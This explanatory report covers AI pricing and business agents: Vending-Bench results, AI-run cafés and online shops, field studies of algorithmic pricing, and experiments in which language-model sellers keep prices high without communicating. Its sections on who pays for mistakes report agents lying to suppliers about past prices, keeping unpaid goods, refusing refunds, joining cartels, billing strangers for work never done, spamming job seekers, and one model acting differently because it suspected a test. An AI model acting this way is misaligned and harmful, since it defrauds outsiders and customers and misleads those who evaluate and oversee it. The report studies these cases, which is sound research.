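All of these results come from 2025 models, and their successors are far better at running a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a business, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. The best models work at the same rate all year and show no sign of the breakdowns that ended earlier runs.

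Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 only $5,422. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, ranked 12th in November, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was in a test, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A score on this benchmark may therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

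Real businesses remain harder for AI agents to run. In spring 2026, Andon Labs let Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro run a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to a conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026), the café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs and did modestly better after a GPT model took over.

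In a test that began on November 30, three current models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses from $18 to $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and still came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 on average. Many human founders would also be losing money after three days, so these results are weak evidence about long-run profit.

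### Who pays for the mistakes

In most of these cases the owner bore the loss. Anthropic's employees got cheap tungsten, and anyone who wanted the fly book could buy a used copy for $35.54. An owner can see such losses in its accounts and has a strong reason to fix the software, as Anthropic did. Collusion raises the owner's profit, so the owner has a reason to leave the software alone, and the customers who pay the higher prices cannot inspect it or switch it off. Public authorities therefore have good reason to concentrate on collusion and leave much of the erratic behaviour to owners.

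An owner's self-interest limits erratic pricing only if the owner notices the problem in time. The booksellers' software changed prices only once a day and still raised a book's price to $23 million. Faster software leaves far less time to notice. In 2012, a faulty program lost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Price cycles like Klein's also blur the contrast between harm to sellers and harm to buyers, since both buyers and the seller that keeps jumping to a higher price lose money.

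Some erratic agents harm people who never dealt with the owner. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. After email providers blocked one agent, based on Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it began sending invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, based on Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. They came to about 40 times the agent's budget, so a spending limit would have protected only its owner. The owner would have made a profit if some of the strangers had paid.

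As agents become more competent, more of the harm they cause may fall on outsiders instead of their owners. On Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 quoting suppliers a false price history, made by multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds, and Opus 5 joined price cartels when it had competitors. Unlike selling a Cybertruck for one dollar, this conduct can raise the owner's profit, so it doesn't show up as a problem in the accounts. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so high profits don't require such conduct.

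## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

In several real markets, prices or profit margins rose after sellers adopted pricing software. The largest increase, almost 40%, was in the margins of German petrol stations whose local rivals had all adopted it. Other estimates are smaller, and some software has lowered prices. No study has proved that a program in commercial use learned to collude, because researchers have mostly seen the prices and not the software that set them.

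Three explanations fit much of the evidence. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, as Q-learning did in simulations. It may follow a simple rule, such as matching any cut, that makes undercutting pointless without learning. Or it may respond to changes in demand better than a manager did, which can raise a seller's profit even if it has no rivals. These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. Collusion and matching rules should make no difference to a seller without competitors. A rule works as soon as the seller switches it on, whereas learning takes time. Software that responds well to demand should cut prices in a slump, whereas colluding sellers would try to keep them up.

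### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government database, which feeds apps that help drivers find cheap fuel. The government introduced this rule because it was worried about tacit collusion, but the database also lets pricing software detect a rival's price cut almost at once. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this data to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

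Stations do not announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from how stations set prices. Two of them describe the method in a summary of the study (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team measured how often each station changed prices in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks, and how strongly they responded to local weather. For each measure, they found the week of the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changes occurred within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

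If each station's four break weeks fell at random over three years, roughly a quarter of stations would have at least two that close together and qualify by chance, so the 20% figure is weak evidence by itself. The timing is better evidence, because most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

Stations that adopt software may also differ from others, for example by having better managers. The team therefore estimated the effect only from adoption linked to encouragement by the brand's headquarters, using the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of that encouragement. Margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose by about 15% on average. The estimate would be wrong if headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

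The increase depended on local competition. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in margins after adopting a pricing algorithm. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In a January 2021 draft of the study, which analysed two-station markets separately, margins did not change if only one station adopted. If both did, margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, and prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

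Better response to demand does not easily explain this pattern, since a station without rivals has at least as much to gain from reading demand correctly. The 2021 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay suggests learning, because a matching rule would have raised margins immediately. Managers may also have taken a year to trust the software with higher prices.

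Where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this result comes from the method, because the team used fast reactions to rivals as one sign of adoption, but the method does not explain the difference between cuts and increases. That difference could come from either learned punishment or simple matching, and Clark and Ershov compare the behaviour to both.

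The weakest step is inferring that a station adopted software, because a station that changed its pricing habits in the summer of 2017 for any other reason would also be counted as an adopter. The estimates also depend on how the team defined a break. The 2021 draft used three measures instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise in margins of 9%. The result for markets where every station adopted hardly changed between versions, which makes it more credible than the average. The team could not see whose software each station used, so two local rivals may have been running the same program. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey stations to find out.

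### Amazon sellers who reset their prices

Amazon offers sellers a rule-based repricing tool, and independent companies sell more elaborate ones. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied what happens when sellers start using such tools. According to *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), his data come from Amazon's Buy Box, the offer that Amazon features for a product.

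At first, sellers that began using repricing tools cut their own prices by 16.9%, and market prices fell by 9.7%. Competition should lower prices when software makes undercutting quick and easy. The companies that sell the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price so that competitors might raise theirs too.

Suppose two sellers use pricing software that undercuts the other, and the price of a toy has fallen from $20 to $11. At midnight, one seller's software raises its price back to $20. The other seller's software is set to stay a cent below the cheapest competitor, so it raises its price to $19.99 without anyone deciding to cooperate. The undercutting then starts again, and both sellers make some sales at high prices before the next reset.

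When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. If this rise followed the fall caused by ordinary repricing in the same market, the two would roughly cancel out. A price of $100 would fall to about $90 when repricing began and return to about $101 after resetting. The software would then have raised prices compared with ordinary repricing, but left them roughly unchanged compared with no software.

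These price cycles resemble those of Klein's Q-learning programs, but here a company designed the costly jump back up and sellers chose to use it. Sellers may have chosen it for products where they expected competitors to follow, so the same strategy might raise prices less elsewhere. Price cycles were still rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price and that cycling could become much more common if the available tools stayed the same. That forecast is weaker evidence than the 11.4% increase, which he estimated from actual prices.

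### Fast and slow retailers

Software can also raise prices when only one seller reacts quickly. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine, including Claritin and Zyrtec, from five large online retailers. Four of the retailers account for more than three million observations. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but some did so more often than others. The faster ones appeared to use automated rules based on rivals' prices.

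In the two-seller market used earlier, a difference in speed can raise prices. Suppose seller A changes its price once a week, and seller B's software responds within the hour with the price that earns B the most. If A charges the competitive price of 1.473, so does B. But if A raises its price, B will raise its own by a smaller amount, so A does best by charging about 1.65, and B responds with about 1.55. Profit per round rises from 0.223 to 0.237 for A and to 0.297 for B. Both prices are above the competitive level, even though B is only making its best reply and neither seller is punishing the other.

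The slower seller may have little reason to catch up. If A bought equally fast software and the two went back to setting prices simultaneously, both prices would return to 1.473 and A would earn less than it did as the slower seller. Brown and MacKay's model likewise shows that under ordinary competition, simple algorithms can raise prices, make them differ between sellers and worsen the effects of mergers. MacKay and the legal scholar Weinstein (2022) conclude for policy that a single firm with a better algorithm can start the harm to consumers.

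Brown and MacKay's study is the weakest field evidence on the size of any price increase. They observed how often retailers changed prices and inferred the retailers' pricing rules from the pattern. Their claim that these rules raised prices depends on their model, because they did not observe prices before and after a retailer adopted faster software.

Pricing algorithms can also lower prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found that the link between algorithm use and high prices was weaker where buyers found it harder to compare products. One possible reason is that sellers on these platforms also bid against each other for advertising. If their software learns to keep those bids low, sellers save money and may pass some of the savings on to buyers.

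### Rental software

American landlords often use software that recommends rents, and many competing buildings use the same product. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which software. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings used such software. For most of the period the two main products were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

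Managers can reject the recommended rents, so the software is not strictly a pricing agent, but they reportedly accept 80–90% of them.

Calder-Wang and Kim first compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings that did not. During the recession of 2008–2010, users charged lower rents and filled more apartments. In the recovery they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Landlords who were only colluding would not have cut rents below their competitors' in a recession, so the software must have helped them respond to demand. Collusion and better response to demand could each explain the higher rents in the recovery.

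Calder-Wang and Kim then found that in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. As more buildings adopt a product, better response to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so it can't produce this pattern alone. The number of nearby buildings using the other product made no significant difference. But unobserved differences in costs could produce the same pattern, so they built a model of tenants' choices in ten cities to test for coordination more directly.

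The model estimates that a typical building loses about 3.26% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If all the buildings in the data raise rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.30%, because tenants have fewer cheaper alternatives. Landlords who maximise joint profit will therefore charge a larger markup over cost than landlords who compete.

Nobody outside the firms can see those costs, but each theory of how landlords behave implies a different figure. For a building that charges the average rent in the data, $1,374 a month, the estimates imply a markup of about $421 and a cost of about $953 if it competed. If it coordinated and its markup was $25 higher, its cost would be about $928. The researchers checked which set of implied costs made more sense. Under the correct theory, unexplained differences in cost should be unrelated to things that affect only the markup, such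 as the number of similar buildings nearby.

For 2009–2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation over competition among users of YieldStar (test statistic 2.93) and among users of LRO (2.67), with both statistics above the usual threshold of 1.96. There was no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other. After RealPage bought LRO, the result for full coordination among all users was inconclusive (1.48), perhaps because the two products continued to run separately.

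Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average user's markup in 2019, or less than 2% of the average rent. They multiply this by 4.2 million apartments to get a total of $1.5 billion a year, but $25 a month for that many apartments is about $1.26 billion a year. The true effect could be larger, because landlords without the software may have raised their rents too.

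A small effect on rents is plausible when buildings are nearly full. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, a full building can't take in tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. Such buildings put little pressure on each other's rents even without coordination, so coordinating rents would raise them only slightly.

In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published its own estimate, *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. It took its measures of how tenants react to rent increases from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, so it is not an independent check on their findings. In that draft, a building that raised rent by 1% alone lost 4.79% of its tenants, while buildings that all raised rent by 1% together lost 1.93%. Those figures have since changed considerably. The Council also set out to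 measure only the harm from coordination, leaving aside any effect of pricing that responds better to demand.

The conduct test is the weakest step in the rental study. It shows which of two theories fits better, but both could be wrong, and the answer depends on the model of tenants' choices. The model also treats each year separately and largely leaves out a landlord's option of keeping an apartment empty now to rent it for more later, which would also raise rents and lower occupancy. Even so, the study has an advantage over the German one because it identifies the software each building used. It found that coordination stopped at the boundary between products, which would be an odd coincidence if the cause were a local cost.

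### Firms that hire people for AI pricing

Studies of single industries can't show whether AI pricing goes with higher markups across the economy. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied that question using American job advertisements from 2010 to early 2024. They counted an advertisement as an AI pricing job if it asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". These jobs rose from 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 to a peak of 1.61% in 2021, then fell to 1.34% in early 2024.

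The team then compared this share with the accounts of listed companies. If a firm's AI share of pricing jobs rose by one percentage point between 2010 and 2023, its markup grew by an additional 0.259% over the period, or about 0.02% a year. This relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the firm. The figure was 1.189% for medium-sized firms, and there was no significant relationship for small or large firms.

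Job advertisements are a rough guide to what software a firm uses. Adams and colleagues' measure missed Uber's first automated surge pricing in 2012 because the engineers who built it didn't have "pricing" in their job descriptions. It also misses firms that buy their software from a vendor, as many petrol stations and landlords do. Firms that hire AI specialists may also be improving in other ways that raise their markups, so the result is a correlation.

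Adams and colleagues explain the link by firms' better knowledge of demand. In their model, a firm with no competitors uses AI to learn what different customers will pay, and its markup rises as it learns. Such a firm has nobody to collude with, so a rising markup alone is not evidence of collusion. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* reports that prices respond more to changes in monetary policy in sectors where AI pricing is more common. This is consistent with AI helping firms respond better to demand, but software that quickly copies competitors' price changes could have the same effect.

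### The missing evidence

Field researchers have found it hard to settle on one explanation for the prices they observe, because quite different programs can produce the same prices. Calder-Wang and Kim note that rental software could produce coordinated rents because its developers wrote joint profit maximisation into the code, because a learning algorithm arrived at it, or because the program had a wrong model of its customers.

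That kind of mistake is easy to make because landlords raise rents when many people want apartments, so past records show high rents alongside full buildings. A program that doesn't account for this demand will underestimate how much higher rents deter tenants, and will recommend raising them. If all its users follow the advice, they will charge more than competing landlords should, and the conduct test may classify them as coordinating.

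Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software also made pricing errors, with markups 49% above the most profitable competitive level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. Software that only corrected such errors would have lowered rents in the first period and raised them in the second.

Shared data also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If one vendor's program learns from many landlords' records, each landlord may set a different rent simply because it knows more, even while competing with the others. A preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, proposes a way to identify rents that are too high for shared information to explain and that would require a threat of punishment to sustain them.

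To determine the cause, a researcher would need to see the program's code, its owner's instructions and its effect on prices in the same market. No study has yet observed all three together. The German team measured the effect on margins but had to infer which stations used software. Calder-Wang and Kim knew which software product they were studying but had no access to its algorithm. In simulations, researchers can read all the code, but a formula stands in for the customers. As of February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim knew of only one earlier empirical study of algorithmic collusion, the German one, not counting work on fixed repricing rules, which they treat separately.

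The evidence is also old. The German data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before any firm could have used a modern language model to set prices.

Competition authorities can demand evidence that researchers cannot. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and settled the case in November 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest using tests like theirs to help decide when an investigation is justified. Investigators could then examine the software to see whether it calculates the best rent for each landlord alone or for all its customers together.

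## Do pricing agents built on language models collude without being told to?

In simulated markets, pricing agents built on language models often keep prices well above the competitive level, even though their instructions mention only profit and they cannot send each other messages. The size of the effect varies widely with the wording of the instructions, which models the sellers use and what market data each model sees. Under some deployment choices, the same model charges competitive prices.

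### Two instructions to GPT-4

Fish and colleagues ran a set of experiments in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Two copies set prices in the two-seller market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The instructions left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was also software.

The instructions came in two versions. In both, the model was to put the user's long-run profit first and explore many pricing strategies. The first version, the profit instruction, added only that the model should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting instruction, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. It also required the model to settle on a strategy only when confident that it was the most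 profitable.

Each version had 21 runs of 300 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds. Sellers with the undercutting instruction charged 1.69 on average and earned about 0.286 each, a profit gain of 0.55. Sellers with the profit instruction charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to monopoly profits. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach that level.

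When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit instruction whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. The undercutting instruction therefore changed how the model used this fact rather than supplying it.

Telling the model to value early profit more had almost no effect on prices. In 12 runs in 2025, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting instruction to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the change, although a less patient seller should find a price cut more tempting. The model's plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

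In February 2026 the researchers tested the profit instruction again with GPT-5.2, also in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 0.272, a profit gain of 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 0.325, so in some runs the two prices must have been far apart or well above the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 was less successful at raising profits than GPT-4 had been, but its prices were still clearly above the competitive level.

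### Plans to avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from sellers with the profit instruction, which also charged more.

A model's stated reasons may not drive its behaviour, so the researchers tested whether the sentences affected prices. They rewound each run to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid sharp price drops that could set off a price war. The model then chose its next price. They did this with three sentences, for both sellers in all 42 runs and for each of rounds 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 trials.

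When the researchers deleted the agents' notes and implanted sentences about price wars, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. That is about 4% of the monopoly markup of 0.925, which Fish and colleagues round to 5%. Deleting the notes could have moved prices by itself, but the researchers also deleted them when they implanted sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. The content of the sentences must therefore matter. The effect is still small, since even the undercutting group charged 0.22 more than the competitive price. Worry about price wars therefore explains only part of that gap.

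It is less clear that the agents punish price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, sellers with the profit instruction cut theirs by about 0.01 on average in the next round. If the rival kept its lower price, the response would build up to about 0.02. Retaliation this weak would not deter a seller that had tried undercutting its rival. If two such sellers were charging 1.925 and one cut its price permanently to 1.66, the other would gradually drop to about 1.87, and the first would earn about 0.39 a round instead of 0.337. An average over many small price movements may understate the response to a large cut. Still, prices seem to have stayed high largely because the agents seldom tried a deep cut for long enough to learn that it raised their profit.

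Language models can also avoid competing by selling different things. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee summarises, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents decide how much of two products to make when each firm could make a different one more cheaply. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply.

Dividing products between two firms can raise both firms' profits. Suppose each of two products sells at 100 minus the total quantity of it on the market, and costs 40 to make at one firm and 50 at the other, with each firm having the lower cost for one product. If both firms compete in both products, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns 722. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price is 70 and each earns 900. Buyers pay more, but because the division also saves production costs, an observer could mistake it for ordinary specialisation.

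### Unequal sellers

In most of these early runs, both sellers had the same model, instructions and data, but real competitors will differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same market and changed one feature at a time. Its agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

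Two sellers told to use a δ of 0.95 settled at 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. When one of them was instead told to use a δ of 0, which gives later rounds no weight, the average fell to 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When both used a δ of 0, they charged the competitive price. The 2025 instruction about early profit may have failed because it expressed only a mild preference, whereas a δ of 0 excludes later rounds entirely.

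Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion. Their figures also fit a simpler reading, in which each patient seller raises prices by about the same amount. The price rise was 22% with two patient sellers, 10% with one patient and one impatient seller, and 0% with two impatient sellers. The 10% rise may not have been collusion either. In a typical run the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60, close to the 1.65 and 1.55 in the earlier example of a slow seller facing a fast one, where neither threatens the other.

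Prices were lower still, at 1.58, or 7% above the competitive level, when one seller saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own record. In a typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices chose 1.60 at the start and stayed there. The better-informed seller tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55. Keppo and colleagues did not test two sellers who both lacked the data, so the result could come from the inequality between the sellers or from one of them having less information.

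Pairing the language model with Q-learning brought prices closest to the competitive level. The Q-learning program had first trained against a copy of itself. The lower of the two prices in the final round averaged 1.51 if the program then stopped learning and 1.58 if it kept learning. The sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds. Q-learning needed tens of thousands of rounds to adapt to a new rival in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, so this experiment shows how such a pair behaves early on but gives little evidence of its long-run behavior.

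Pairing models of different sizes barely protected buyers. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced one of the two larger ones, the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but the average price was still 1.78.

Price rises fell as the number of sellers grew, but by less than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues report rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measure all three from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and the demand formula gives the figures below.

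| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

With three sellers, the price was exactly the monopoly price. With four, prices rose above the competitive level by about as much as with two. With five, prices never settled, and the figure given is the lowest price in the last round, which was still about 15% above the competitive price.

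In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. The average was 2.00 when the sellers had unequal patience and 2.09 when they had unequal data. Keppo and colleagues count these results as further evidence that differences between sellers weaken collusion, and buyers did pay less. But the results complicate the case for variety, because the differences also corrected a pricing mistake that had reduced the sellers' profits. Two sellers who both charge 2.31 earn only about 0.24 each, hardly more than under competition, because so many buyers leave the market. At 2.00 each earns about 0.33, nearly the monopoly profit.

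### Who leads and who profits

The sellers in these experiments mostly ran the same model. In October 2026 Lee published an experiment that mixed models in a market with four sellers. He used the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each company allowed. He tested 11 combinations: four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. He ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, giving the agents a shortened form of the profit instruction and a table of the last 20 rounds.

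The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column shows how well buyers did, where 0 is how they would do under a monopoly and 1 is how they would do under competition.

| Sellers' models | Average price | Profit gain | Buyers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
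| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest profit gain and the highest prices. Their prices drifted for all 200 rounds, usually to around 3, where few buyers remained. Anyone judging that market by profit alone would think it was competitive.

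Much of the rest follows from each model's opening price. Every Gemini seller in every run began at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell as sellers undercut one another, but after about 30 rounds Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing their prices, so the market tended to stay at whatever level it had reached. Gemini starts highest and its prices stop falling at the highest level, so it raises prices in the markets it joins. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the price settled at its opening level of 3.00, and the sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

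The seller that leads prices up gains less than a rival that slightly undercuts it. When Gemini shared the market with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek achieved a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely responded when a rival undercut it. After round 30, it cut its price in only 22% of the cases in which it had just been undercut. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

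Fish and colleagues found the same thing with a single model. When one GPT-4 seller had the profit instruction and its rival had the undercutting instruction, the seller with the profit instruction charged more and earned less. In Keppo and colleagues' typical run with models of different sizes, the larger model held prices steady early on. Once the smaller one had settled near 1.80, the larger model moved to 1.75 and collected the extra sales. A leader can therefore end up profiting if it later prices below its follower.

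Lee's averages for mixed markets are less certain than his account of the agents' behaviour. Across all combinations, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On his main test, none of the seven individual mixing effects remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking of the models will also soon be out of date, because he tested only the cheapest versions and each company replaces them often.

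### One model, connected in two ways

The choice of model does not determine the outcome either. Bichler and colleagues, also in October 2026, got high prices or competitive ones from the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, depending on how they connected it to the market.

Their main market is harsher than the one used so far. Two firms sell an identical product that costs 0.10 to make, and all 1,000 buyers go to the cheaper firm if it charges at most 0.36. If the prices are equal, the firms split the buyers evenly. Most of the agents choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart, so the competitive outcome is a small range from 0.100 to 0.126. When both firms charge 0.126, each earns a margin of two steps on half the buyers. A firm that undercuts by one step earns the same profit, because it makes a margin of one step on all the buyers. At any higher shared price, undercutting earns more.

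Standard learning algorithms compete in this market if they have enough time. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination for ten million rounds. One of the seven, UCB, adds a bonus for rarely tried prices. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive range. Pairs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned reached that range within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000.

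The first way of connecting Gemini copies the original GPT-4 set-up. The model posts a price every round after reading the raw record of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices. In the second, the model acts only once every 25 or 50 rounds. It reads a summary of how each of its own prices has performed, which leaves out the rival's prices, and returns a probability for each of the 21 prices. A program then uses those probabilities to draw a price each round until the model's next turn.

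With two sellers of the first kind, buyers kept 15% of the available gains, which implies an average price of about 0.32. With two of the second kind, they kept 95% and paid about 0.11. The instructions do not explain the difference, because prices in the 50-round version still ended up near the competitive level even though it used the profit instruction.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers returned to the earlier two-product market and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the raw record with a summary cut the rise above the competitive price roughly in half, and doing both cut it further. At least 96% of the agents' notes discussed the rival when they had raw records and could see its prices, compared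 with at most 6% when they had summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. In the latter case, the agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had sold well.

A simple search rule reproduces most of what the summary-reading agents do. The rule keeps more than half of its previous probabilities, favours prices that have recently earned well, and penalises any price above the one it has been using most. When two sellers follow it, their prices gradually fall together, because a high price that a rival undercuts sells nothing. Agents that read raw records wrote more often than the summary-reading agents that a profitable price cut might lower the rival's future prices, and they sometimes decided against the cut for that reason.

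The result was different when Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that reads raw records with one that reads summaries and issues probabilities every round. When both could see the rival's prices, the first seller charged the maximum price of 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The second charged the same price in two thirds of those rounds, and in the rest it went one step lower and took every buyer. It earned 66% of the joint profit. The researchers call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, with one seller's high price as the anchor and the other seller pricing just below it.

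Hiding the first seller's price from the second did not restore competition. The second seller could tell from its own sales that high prices still worked, and it followed the first seller's price up. The first sometimes undercut the second to win back buyers, then returned to a high price. The average fell from 0.36 to 0.26, still far above the competitive range, and the second seller took 71% of the profit. Each of these mixed markets had only one run, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

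Sellers also have a reason to adopt such agents even if prices stay low. Over 2,000 rounds, the agent that reads summaries every 25 rounds took 71–72% of the joint profit against four standard algorithms, because it undercut them while they were still experimenting. This advantage depends on a slow opponent, since an algorithm that made full use of the visible prices took 71% of the profit against an agent reading raw records.

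### Does variety protect buyers?

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect pricing agents to collude without being told to. It models two sellers who take price recommendations from the same language model, which has an internal leaning towards high prices that changes as its developer retrains it. Competitive pricing is the only lasting outcome if the recommendations follow this leaning loosely, but high prices can also last if they follow it closely enough. In that case, the model's initial leaning determines which outcome occurs. Settings that make a model's answers more consistent can therefore make collusion more likely.

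Agreement between the sellers' recommendations matters for the same reason as in the two-price market described earlier, where sellers whose experiments coincided learned to charge the high price. If a shared adviser recommends 1.925 and 1.473 equally often, the high price earns more on average when the two sellers get the same recommendation in more than about 69% of rounds. A developer who retrained the model on its results would then push it towards high prices. Two unrelated models would recommend the same price less often.

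Retraining cannot explain the collusion in the experiments, because the models did not change between rounds. Different models colluded about as readily as identical ones in these experiments. Lee supports this with his own comparison and with work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired models from different companies in a market like that of Lin and colleagues and found about as much collusion as in same-model pairs.

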